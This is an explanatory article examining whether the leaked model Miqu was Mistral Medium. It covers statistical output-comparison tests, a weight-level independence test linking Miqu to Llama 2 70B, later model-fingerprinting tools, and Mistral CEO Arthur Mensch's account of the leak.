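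Miqu is unlikely to be a pure imitation, for several reasons. Mistral opened the API on 11 December 2023, so an imitator would have had less than seven weeks before miqudev's first upload. Miqu's MMLU score was also well above the 68.9% Meta reported for Llama 2 70B, and fine-tuning on a chat model's answers changes style much more readily than it adds knowledge across the test's 57 subjects. An imitator would also have had to train the model for its unusual rotary base, which has nothing to do with Mistral Medium's style. This evidence is not conclusive, since a well-funded imitator could have done more than fine-tune.

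The other explanation, that Mistral trained two different models on much the same data, is harder to exclude. Customers would have noticed the similarity. Miqu could then be an earlier or weaker model related to Mistral Medium, which would fit Mensch's description of it as an old model. The long context doesn't help to distinguish between these explanations. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* gives that model a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same as on Miqu's card, but Mistral Large, released in February 2024, also had that limit.

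Measurements on other models support this concern. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) estimated how much the answers of 13 language models differed. Models from the same family usually gave more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. They suggested that training data affects how alike two models sound more than size does. Close similarity between Miqu and Mistral Medium is therefore good evidence of a connection with Mistral, but much weaker evidence that the two models were identical.

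### Changes behind the API

The comparison is also difficult because a provider can replace the model behind an API without changing its name, while a downloaded file stays the same. Mistral had said at launch that "mistral-medium" was then serving a prototype, so a later replacement was possible.

In *Is there an optimal temperature and top-p for code generation*, the user Siml tested Mistral Medium on Julia programming tasks with 36 combinations of temperature and top-p. After about 200 runs, the best combination had raised the score from 54 to 87 out of 100. The advantage disappeared when Siml ran the full benchmark with those settings, and different settings scored best when Siml repeated the search a day later. Siml concluded that Mistral had updated the model.

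Siml wrote that the API had launched "last week", which places the test in the second half of December 2023, more than a month before the leak became public. The evidence for an update is also fairly weak. Two hundred runs over 36 combinations is an average of fewer than six runs each, so the combination with the highest score was probably helped by luck and would do worse the next time. Siml anticipated this objection and replied that the best settings had been consistent within each day. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the post includes no announcement from Mistral or other direct evidence of an update.

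Mistral's records don't establish exactly which version of Mistral Medium customers were using in late January 2024, because the model had no version number at first. Mistral AI's *Changelog* shows that the company labelled it "mistral-medium-2312" only on 26 February 2024. On the same day, the company wrote in *Au Large* (2024) that it was keeping mistral-medium and "not updating" it for now. The label's digits, which stand for December 2023, suggest that the model in use in late January still dated from December, though Mistral could have changed it within that month and kept the same label.

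A mismatch between Miqu and the API in late January would not have shown that Miqu had never been Mistral Medium, because Miqu might have matched the version that Mistral served in the first days but not a later one.

### A two-sample test

Gao and colleagues treated comparing a model with an API as a standard statistical problem. A tester collects samples of answers from a known model and from the API, then tests whether both could have come from the same source. The method needs only text, so it would have suited Mistral Medium.

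First, the tester chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each one from both sources, with the same settings. Next comes a measure of similarity for any two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues had the best results with a simple one, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

distance = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

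If the sources are the same, answers from different samples should be about as similar as answers within each sample, and the distance will be close to zero. If the sources differ, answers within each sample will be more alike, and the distance will be positive.

Suppose Miqu answers a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the API answers with "a cat sat here" and "a dog sat here". Miqu's two answers have the same word at three of four positions, so their similarity is 0.75. The API's two answers also have a similarity of 0.75. The four pairs with one answer from each source have similarities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.25. The distance is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

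To find out whether this could be chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, divides them into two groups at random, and calculates the distance again. With four answers there are only three ways to make two pairs:

| Grouping | Similarity within each group | Average similarity between groups | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu's answers against the API's | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
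| Both first answers against both second answers | 0.50 and 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Miqu's first and the API's second against the other two | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The p-value is the share of groupings with a distance at least as large as that of the real grouping. Here it is one in three, so the result could easily be luck, even though the answers look different. Four answers from each source would give 35 groupings and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.03. A handful of matching or differing screenshots therefore can't settle the question.

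A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it by comparing models with altered versions of themselves. They used 25 prompts at a time, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. With ten answers per prompt from each source, the median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. The test also usually detected light fine-tuning.

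Comparing characters instead of tokens makes the test weaker, but it is necessary when two models may split text differently. When comparing characters, the test always distinguished models from different families. It was less reliable for models from the same family, distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3 8B in 76% of trials and from Llama 3.1 70B in 75%.

Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company's API serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models, whose public weights allowed a comparison with the originals. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from the original model's.

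Quantisation or a different setting could also cause an endpoint to fail the test, so a failure did not prove that the company was serving the wrong model. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and in an example from one of them, the answers were less varied than the original model's. Teortaxes had used Perplexity's site to access Mistral Medium. The 2024 audit covered other, later models, but it is a reason not to treat answers from a third party's site as equivalent to the developer's.

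A yes or no from this test would not have been enough to identify Miqu. The leaked files were quantised, and Mistral may have served a higher-precision version. With enough answers, the test could have detected that difference even if both versions came from the same original weights. It might also have missed a difference between two closely related models.

The size of the distance between Miqu and the Mistral Medium API would have been more useful than the p-value. A tester could have measured it and compared it with the distance between an open 70B model and its own five-bit version, and with the distance between Mistral Medium and Mixtral. If Miqu's distance from the API was about as small as the first of these and much smaller than the second, quantisation alone could have explained the difference between Miqu and Mistral Medium. Miqu could still have been a very close relative of Mistral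 Medium, such as an earlier version from the same training run.

### What remains of the 2024 API

Nobody outside Mistral AI can now collect new answers from the original Mistral Medium. The company retired it on 16 June 2025, less than two months after the conference where Gao and colleagues presented their test. According to Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, requests to a retired model return an error. The name "mistral-medium-latest" still works but points to the newest version, so anyone using it for a comparison with Miqu would be testing a different model.

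HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project, ran Mistral Medium on many tasks in February 2024 and published the results, so some of Mistral Medium's old answers are still available. The files from Stanford HELM (2024) include the model's answers to GSM8K problems, and another Stanford HELM set covers French-to-English translation. Someone could give Miqu the same prompts today and compare its answers with the saved ones.

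HELM usually saves one answer per question, with randomness turned off, so these files probably can't show how much Mistral Medium's answers varied. They would still allow the question-by-question comparison of mistakes. Mixtral, whose weights remain public, could serve as a control. If Miqu shared many more wrong answers with Mistral Medium than Mixtral did, that would be stronger evidence than any of the comparisons from January 2024.

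## Comparing Miqu's weights with Llama 2's

The strongest technical evidence about Miqu's origin comes from comparing its weights with those of Llama 2 70B. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models share an ancestor and applies it to Miqu, among other models. Miqu's weights matched Llama 2's far too closely for chance to explain.

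Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University presented the test in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The test needs the weights of both models, so nobody outside Mistral could run it on Mistral Medium.

### The null hypothesis

Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning and continued pretraining start from an existing model's weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption a statistical test can reject, is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights.

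Under this definition, two models with different starting weights are independent even if their developers used the same training data, or trained one model to imitate the other's answers. This avoids a problem with comparing answers, which can be similar in separate models trained on the same data. But the test also can't detect imitation. If somebody had fine-tuned Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers, the test would connect the result to Llama 2 but not to Mistral Medium.

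### Why the order of hidden units matters

The test looks at the feed-forward networks, which contain about 82% of the weights in each of Miqu's layers. A feed-forward network is made up of hidden units, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. Unit k has one row in a table called the gate projection (G), one row in the up projection (U) and one column in the down projection (D). For an input x, the network calculates

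output = sum over all units k of D_k × σ(G_k · x) × (U_k · x),

where σ is a fixed function that is the same for every unit. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. If someone moved unit 7 to position 20,000 in all three tables, the model would still give the same answers.

The random starting weights have no preferred order either, and the usual training methods treat all positions alike. If developers train two models separately, unit 7 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 7 in the other than any other unit there. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit in place, so unit 7 in the new model will usually still resemble unit 7 in the old model more than it resembles any other unit.

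This suggests a simple test, which is to measure how similar two models are, shuffle the units of one of them many times, and check whether the original order gives a closer match than the shuffled ones. Zhu and colleagues tried this using the distance between the two sets of weights as the measure of similarity. But 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01, and each further shuffle takes more computing time. They therefore designed a second version that needs no shuffling, and used that version on Miqu.

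### From matched rows to a p-value

The faster version has four steps:

1. Take the up-projection tables from the same layer of both models, and calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. This is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated rows.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well this pairing agrees with the original order, and convert the result into a p-value.
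4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values by Fisher's method.

Suppose a layer has only five rows, and the best pairing follows the original order except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

| Row in the first model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match in the second model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With h rows, Spearman's correlation is

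r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (h × (h² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The next formula converts r into a quantity whose distribution statisticians know:

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.9 × √(3 / 0.19) ≈ 3.58.

Under a t-distribution with h − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, a random order would give a value above 3.58 about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. This approximation is rough for such a small table. Five rows have 120 possible orders, and five of these agree with the original at least this well (the perfect order and the four with a single swapped pair of neighbours), so the exact p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. The approximation is much better with thousands of rows.

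Fisher's method adds up the natural logarithms of the layers' p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the null hypothesis is true, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p-values of 0.02 each give a combined p-value of about 0.0035. The method requires the p-values to be independent when the models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues proved that they are, using the fact that reordering the units in one layer has no effect on the others.

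Miqu is much larger than the example. According to alpindale's settings file, it has 80 layers with 28,672 rows each, so the first step produces about 822 million similarities per layer. With this many rows, the correlation between unrelated models is usually within about 0.006 of zero. Even a correlation of 0.03 in one layer would have a p-value of about 0.0000002.

### The result for Miqu

Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with three other models whose feed-forward tables have the same dimensions:

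| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Miqu | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

The reported p-value for Miqu is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest positive number that a computer's standard 64-bit format can hold at full precision. The true p-value is probably even smaller.

The other two results are expected from unrelated models, whose p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 70B is an especially useful control because Meta also made it and gave it the same number of layers and hidden units as Llama 2 70B, yet the two did not match. This answers the objection that Miqu could have had Llama 2's dimensions without any of its weights.

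The results list Miqu as "miqu-1-70b-pytorch", the name of alpindale's converted copy. That copy raises two possible concerns, since alpindale made it from the compressed five-bit file and the first version contained a conversion error. The error probably affected the query and key tables, which this test does not use. An accidental reordering of the rows would make related models look unrelated, and it could hardly make 28,672 rows match Llama 2's.

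Compression is not a serious problem either, because it changes each weight only slightly and leaves the direction of a row almost the same. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measured this on a four-bit version of Mistral 7B, which is more compressed than the file alpindale used. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the 16-bit original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

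The tiny p-value measures how strong the evidence is for a connection between Miqu's weights and Llama 2's, not how similar the weights are. With so many rows, even a faint connection produces overwhelming evidence. A correlation of only 0.03 in each of the 80 layers would push the combined p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The published result therefore can't show whether Miqu's developers changed Llama 2 a little or a lot. It also doesn't show that every layer came from Llama 2, because a strong match in a few layers would also make the combined p-value extremely small.

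### Tests on models with known histories

Zhu and colleagues checked the test's accuracy on 21 models with the smaller Llama 7B design, whose origins their developers had documented. Some were trained from scratch, and the rest were fine-tuned from those. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were not. All 69 related pairs had p-values at the 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ limit, and the p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as they should be.

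One of the related models was Llemma, a model for mathematics. Its developers started from Llama 2's weights and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. Llemma is a helpful comparison for Miqu because it shows that the original order of the units can survive long continued pretraining, not only light fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues also checked for false alarms between models with nearly identical training. They trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the p-values from the up-projection test were all between 0.64 and 0.82. The training runs were short by commercial standards, but they showed no sign that shared data pushed the units into the same order.

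For comparison, the researchers measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It did not distinguish related models from unrelated ones. The table gives the logarithm of the divergence between Llama 2 7B and several models, where a lower value means more similar predictions.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Log of the divergence | p-value from the weights |
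|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The first-generation Llama 7B, which Meta trained separately, made predictions closer to Llama 2's than any of the three related models did. The predictions of Amber, a model from a different developer, were also closer than those of CodeLlama and Llemma. This is another reason to be cautious about the January 2024 comparisons of Miqu and Mistral Medium, which relied only on the models' answers.

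A test that uses only outputs can still be useful if it compares the similarity between two models with the similarity among unrelated ones. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) took this approach in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* and found that fine-tuned models usually keep enough of the original's behaviour for a statistical test to detect. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a related method that picks out a model's likely ancestors from a list of candidates. When a list of 50 contained two real ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and selected 2.1 models on average. Their benchmark excluded models with more than 3 billion parameters, so it did not include Miqu.

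A third method would suit a developer that suspects someone of using its model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), who include three of the four researchers who tested Miqu, relied on models' tendency to remember text from late in their training better than text from the beginning. If a suspect model remembers text better the later it appears in the developer's training data, it probably descends from the developer's model. The test needs only the suspect model's answers, or even just text it has written, but whoever runs it has to know the order of the training data, which for Mistral's models normally only Mistral does.

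### Assumptions and weaknesses

The p-value is valid only if the random starting weights favour no particular order of the hidden units and the training method treats all positions alike. Common methods such as Adam meet the second condition, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, complicates the proof, but Zhu and colleagues extended it to cover dropout, and developers of large language models now rarely use the technique.

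Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions. In the Miqu comparison, Llama 2 met them, so the result doesn't depend on trusting miqudev or knowing how Miqu was trained. The calculation also requires both models to have the same number of hidden units, which Miqu and Llama 2 70B do.

The test's main weakness is that someone can hide a relationship by rearranging a copied model in ways that don't affect its answers. The p-value would then look like that of an unrelated model, so a high p-value is poor evidence of independence if somebody had a reason to hide the copying. This doesn't weaken the finding about Miqu, because such a disguise can't make unrelated models look related.

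Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for disguised models. A unit's gate row and up row have to stay together for the network to keep working, so the test matches the units of two models once by their gate values and once by their up values, then checks whether the matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings should agree even after someone has reordered the units. The researchers could not prove that the output is an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs. The test still detected the relationship after they replaced the feed-forward network in one layer of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with a newly trained one, which they tried for each of the 32 layers in turn.

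This second test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers Meta kept when making the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B. It could also show whether Miqu's 80 layers match Llama 2's one by one, or whether someone stacked layers from several Llama 2 models in a different order. Zhu and colleagues did not publish a layer-by-layer comparison for Miqu.

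### What the match establishes

The result shows that Miqu and Llama 2 70B share an ancestor, but Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that Miqu "is derived from Llama 2-70B". The test alone can't establish this, because it gives the same kind of result for a parent and child as for two models with a common parent. They acknowledge this limitation at the end of the paper.

The dates make the stronger claim reasonable. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, six months before the first Miqu file appeared, so Llama 2 can't be descended from Miqu. For the two to be siblings, Miqu's developers would have needed an unreleased Meta model from before Llama 2 was finished. It is much more likely that they started from Llama 2 70B or one of its public descendants, such as Meta's chat version, though the test can't show which.

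This match rules out a new model trained from scratch using Llama 2's published design. It could still come from a merge, because an average of several fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 would keep the units in the same order and match just as strongly. The main evidence against a simple merge is still Miqu's unusual rotary base.

The test also does not show who did the later training or what data they used. The weights would match Llama 2's in the same way if a hobbyist, a university or another company had continued the training. Zhu and colleagues call Miqu a leaked Mistral model, but their source for this is Mensch's post on X.

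It is also unclear whether Miqu was Mistral Medium. Mistral could run the test on the two models, but a tiny p-value would show only that they were related, which would be true of any two models the company had made from Llama 2. A more direct check would be to compress Mistral Medium's weights to five bits with the version of llama.cpp that miqudev probably used. If the weights were the same, the result should match the leaked file almost number for number. Mistral has not published such a comparison.

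### Lineage tools from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since developed several other ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights. None seems to have been tried on Miqu, although some could answer questions that the Stanford result leaves open.

The most practical tool is modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026. It creates a fingerprint of a model from small samples of its weights. Downloading a 7-billion-parameter model normally means fetching about 15 GB, but modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 MB, which takes about two minutes. It always samples the same positions in each table, so it can compare the fingerprints of different models directly. It also reads GGUF files, the format miqudev used, and restores the original row order of the query and key tables, which llama.cpp's converter changes.

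Each fingerprint combines four kinds of evidence:

- how widely the weights in each layer vary
- the values of small tables, such as those that scale a layer's input
- the sampled weights themselves
- singular values, which describe how strongly a table stretches its inputs in different directions and stay the same if someone reorders the rows

modelDNA compares the fingerprint with those of 37 base models and gives one of eight verdicts, such as "fine-tune", "quantized copy" or "no match", with an estimated probability. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 90%, and describes results between 50% and 90% as suggestive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious limits because they considered a false accusation worse than a missed match. They had in mind a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's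 Qwen2.5-14B. The number was hard to interpret until people knew that unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure.

In a test with 13 models of known parentage, modelDNA identified the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 comparisons with wrong candidates. The sample is small, and Bin Adil and Aamir set the probabilities using artificial examples, so they recommend trusting the ranking of candidates more than the exact percentages. Miqu is not among their test models or the disputes they discuss.

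modelDNA could also help with the merge theory. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool can estimate the proportions from the fingerprints. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published a recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Even so, it labelled the case "ambiguous" because two of the parents were very similar. The user also has to supply a list of possible parents, and with an incomplete list the proportions can be misleading. For Miqu, this would mean guessing which Llama 2 models somebody might have combined.

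Another method could indicate how much training separates Miqu from Llama 2. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the first and last weight matrices of a network block, which cancels out the order of the hidden units. They then remove a pattern common to all trained models of this type and compare what is left. The score is close to 1 for near copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. Compared with Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996, while CodeLlama, which had extensive continued pretraining, scored 0.336. None of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

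A score near 1 for Miqu would suggest light fine-tuning, while one closer to CodeLlama's would support Mensch's description of a model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Thakur and Khoury tested only 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 family, so a researcher would first need to see how known 70B descendants score. The method can't show which of two models came first. Its p-values are also much weaker than the Stanford test's, because they depend on how many unrelated models are available for comparison. With seven, the p-value can't go below one in eight.

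Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried to distinguish degrees of relationship between models. They compared how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs, this distinguished between unrelated models, models of different sizes in the same series, and models with a common base. For models with a common base, they also compared the main directions in the weight tables, which differed with the amount of data and the method used in later training. The second comparison might give some idea of the type of training Miqu received after Llama 2, though only by reference to models whose training is known.

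Other researchers have focused on more heavily altered models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a method that also gives p-values. It identified all the known relationships among 25 models, including smaller models cut from larger ones and mixtures of experts built from ordinary models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a compact fingerprint that can be calculated from the stored weights without running the model. This would be convenient for Miqu, since running the full 16-bit copy requires several expensive graphics processors.

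## What Mistral's chief executive confirmed

The weights show that Miqu descends from Llama 2, but not who continued the training. On 31 January 2024, Arthur Mensch confirmed that it was Mistral in a short post on X, most of which VentureBeat reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" that Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". To start working quickly with "a few selected customers", he explained, Mistral had retrained Llama 2 as soon as its whole computing cluster was available, and pretraining ended on the day Mistral 7B came out. He added that the company had "made good progress since".

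There is little reason to doubt that Mistral made the model. The company had been presenting its own models as better than Llama 2, so it would gain nothing by falsely claiming a model built on Llama 2 as its own. Outsiders can check only some of the other claims in the post.

### The employee and the customer

Nobody outside Mistral has published evidence that the leak came from a customer, but there is evidence from before the leak that customers could have had the weights. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, published on 27 September 2023, Mistral AI said it would offer paid models for customers to run on their own machines or in a private cloud. It promised to supply these as "white-box solutions", with the weights and the source code.

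On the same day, *The economics of trading equity for compute are not great* (Smith, 2023) reported that Mistral was working with four clients. Mensch named only one, and nothing connects that company with the leak. Mistral's public API did not open until 11 December, so a customer who wanted to use a large Mistral model in the autumn needed either a copy of the weights or private access.

This makes Mensch's account plausible, but the same would be true if one of Mistral's own employees had leaked the file. Mensch did not explain how the company traced the leak to a customer. The watermark may have identified the copy, or the customer's employee may have admitted leaking it.

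Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" also left the motive vague, though it suggests the employee admired the model and wanted to share it. Demirkol wrote that the employee had leaked it "accidentally". Mensch did not say that, and an accident is hard to reconcile with an anonymous account that uploaded three files and wrote a model card.

### The quantised and watermarked copy

Anyone who downloaded the files could confirm that they were quantised, but Mensch's sentence does not make clear who quantised them. Mistral may have given customers a quantised model, or the employee may have received 16-bit weights and compressed them before the upload.

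In the discussion under the edit that arthurmensch proposed on Hugging Face, one user wrote, without giving a source or proof, that the leaked file was a quantised version Mistral had shared with some partners. The user thought somebody might have made the smaller files from it. If this is right, the five-bit file is probably the closest to what the customer received, and no 16-bit copy ever left Mistral. Nexesenex guessed, also without proof, that miqudev had made the smallest file from 16-bit weights, which would suggest that a 16-bit copy did leave the company.

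Mensch's statement is the only evidence for the watermark. He did not say whether it was in the weights or in the model's output, or whether it differed between customers' copies. Another user in the discussion asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. The reply about partners suggests not, because if Mistral did the quantising, it would have been part of preparing the marked copy. Nobody from Mistral joined the discussion, and no outsider seems to have reported finding a watermark in Miqu.

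### Ten weeks of retraining

The best-supported part of Mensch's statement is that Miqu came from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues found the connection in the weights, and cekal had run the 16-bit copy with Llama 2 70B's tokenizer on 30 January, the day before Mensch's post. Being right about this makes Mensch only slightly more credible on the rest, because users had already guessed it and a denial would have been easy to disprove.

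The dates limit how long the retraining can have taken:

| Date | Event | Days from the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | −71 |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B; Miqu's pretraining ends, according to Mensch | 0 |
| 11 December 2023 | Mistral opens its API, including Mistral Medium | 75 |
| 26 January 2024 | miqudev uploads the first file | 121 |
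| 31 January 2024 | Mensch posts his statement | 126 |

Mistral therefore had at most 71 days, and probably fewer, because Mensch said that the work began only once the company had its whole cluster, the group of linked computers on which it trained models. He did not say when that was. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) thanks the cloud company CoreWeave for round-the-clock help in "marshalling our cluster", as well as the operators of Leonardo, a European supercomputer. This confirms that Mistral had a cluster by the autumn, but not how big it was or when all of it became available.

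A rough calculation shows that the schedule was feasible. Mistral told Smith that training Mistral 7B had taken about 200,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one specialised processor running for an hour. The computing needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and Miqu has about 9.5 times as many as Mistral 7B. Training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 200,000 × 9.5 = 1.9 million GPU hours, or about 1,100 processors running continuously for 71 days, or 2,800 for four weeks. At the market price Smith gives, $2 to $2.50 an hour, this would have cost $3.8 to $4.8 million, which Mistral could have afforded after raising €105 million in June. Mistral may also have used far fewer tokens, because it started from Llama 2, which had already been trained.

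Mensch called the work both retraining and pretraining, which suggests continued pretraining rather than just a light fine-tune. Miqu's raised rotary base and its MMLU score, several points above Llama 2 70B's, are consistent with continued pretraining. The amount and content of the extra training text are unknown.

Some indirect evidence supports the end date. On 27 September Mistral AI wrote that it was "already training much larger models", and Smith's article also mentions larger models. Both statements come from the company, but they are four months older than the leak, so Mistral can't have made them to fit Mensch's later account. Neither mentions a 70B model or the use of Llama 2, and only Mensch has said that the run ended on that exact day.

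### An old model, distributed "quite openly"

By Mensch's dates, Mistral finished pretraining Miqu about four months before the model leaked. "Old" was a fair description, since Mistral was less than a year old and had released Mixtral in the meantime. Mistral must also have fine-tuned Miqu to follow instructions after pretraining, but Mensch did not say when.

The finished chat model may have been much less than four months old. Jiang and colleagues described the chat version of Mistral 7B as a "simple and preliminary demonstration", tuned on public datasets without any special techniques. In December, when Mistral AI announced its API, it described more advanced methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If Miqu's style was as close to Mistral Medium's as users thought, its later training probably had more in common with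 the December methods than with those of September, though this is only an inference from style.

Mensch also had a commercial reason to stress the model's age. Customers were paying for Mistral Medium, and a leaked model described as outdated threatened that business less than one described as current. A participant in the discussion of the attribution request saw no reason for Mistral to lie about the model, but the company did have this reason to choose wording that favored it.

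The phrase "distributed quite openly" in the statement is odd, because Mensch also referred to "a few selected customers" and no public release of the model before miqudev's upload is known. He may have meant that Mistral gave the model to partners without many precautions, or that it made no secret of doing so. A looser reading would include customers who used the model through an API, but they would not have had a copy of the model to leak.

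### Whether Miqu was Mistral Medium

Mensch's quoted words mention neither Mistral Medium nor a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. The Decoder did not go beyond what he said, but others did. On 30 January, before the statement, AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), an issue of a newsletter that summarises online discussions, said that Miqu could be a leak of Mistral Medium or an imitation of it, "not proven either way". A later headline in the same newsletter described miqudev's model as "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint".

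People who said that Miqu "was" Mistral Medium could have meant any of three things:

- **Same weights:** Miqu is a compressed copy of the model that Mistral served as "mistral-medium".
- **Earlier checkpoint:** Mistral trained Miqu further, and the result became Mistral Medium.
- **Separate model:** Mistral built the two models in different training runs but used similar data and tuning.

The main evidence that Miqu and Mistral Medium had the same weights is how closely their answers and scores matched in users' tests. Mistral's description of Medium also fits. In the December announcement, Mistral wrote that the endpoint "currently serves a prototype model" that it was testing "in a deployed setting". But the two cheaper endpoints ran finished models. A 70B model that Mistral had hurriedly adapted from Llama 2 to have something to show customers could reasonably be called a prototype. If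 Mistral already had such a model in the autumn, putting it behind the new API would have been the quickest way to offer something stronger than Mixtral.

Any unfinished model could be called a prototype, and the announcement does not say how Mistral made this one. It does say that the company pretrains its models on data from the open web, but that would be true whether this model was trained from scratch or began as Llama 2.

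Mensch's remark about progress since September fits better if Miqu was an earlier checkpoint. Mistral had 75 days between the end of Miqu's pretraining and the launch of the API, enough time to train the model further or tune it again. Customers with early access would then have kept the older version while the API served the newer one. The small differences in benchmark scores can't confirm this. The remark is also weak evidence, because Mensch could have been thinking of Mixtral, or of Mistral Large, which the company released less than four weeks later.

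Mensch's use of the word "old" does not rule out identical weights, even though Mistral Medium was still the company's best product in January. Mistral AI's changelog for 26 February also lists mistral-medium as an "old model". Mistral used the phrase there to distinguish Medium from the versions of Small and Large that were new that day, so the match with Mensch's wording may be a coincidence. Still, the company was willing to call Medium old while selling it.

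Mistral's plans are the first reason to think that Mistral Medium was a separate model from Miqu. On the day that Miqu's pretraining supposedly ended, the company wrote that it was "shifting toward novel architectures". The first public result was Mixtral, a mixture of experts. Mistral Medium could have been a larger mixture of experts, and so neither Miqu nor a simple continuation of it. Similar training data and tuning would then have to explain why the two models gave similar answers. This is possible, but Mistral would have had to produce two strong models within a few months that were hard to tell apart in use.

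The *Mistral Medium* listing on OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, gives Medium a knowledge cutoff of September 2023, the month Miqu's pretraining ended. The match would be a useful clue if the cutoff date came from Mistral, but the listing gives no source. The listing also dates Medium's release to 10 January 2024, a month after Mistral launched it, so that date may be when OpenRouter added the model. Even if the cutoff is correct, a new model trained in October or November could have used text collected in September.

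Miqu was probably either the model behind the December API or a slightly earlier version of it. Either would explain the similar answers, the "prototype" label and the timing without assuming a second model that nobody has described. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which it was, or to rule out a separate model.

Mistral has released the weights of a later model, the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5, on Hugging Face. Anyone can compare them with Miqu's, but that would show nothing about the Mistral Medium model of December 2023.

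### The name "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01"

Some users thought they knew Miqu's internal name. In the discussion that mrfakename started, one who suggested that Mistral had made the model for investors called it "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01". The name is believable because "70b" is Miqu's size, "instruct" is Mistral's usual word for a model trained to follow instructions, and "alpha01" would suit a first test version. It would also fit Mensch's account of a model made quickly for early customers.

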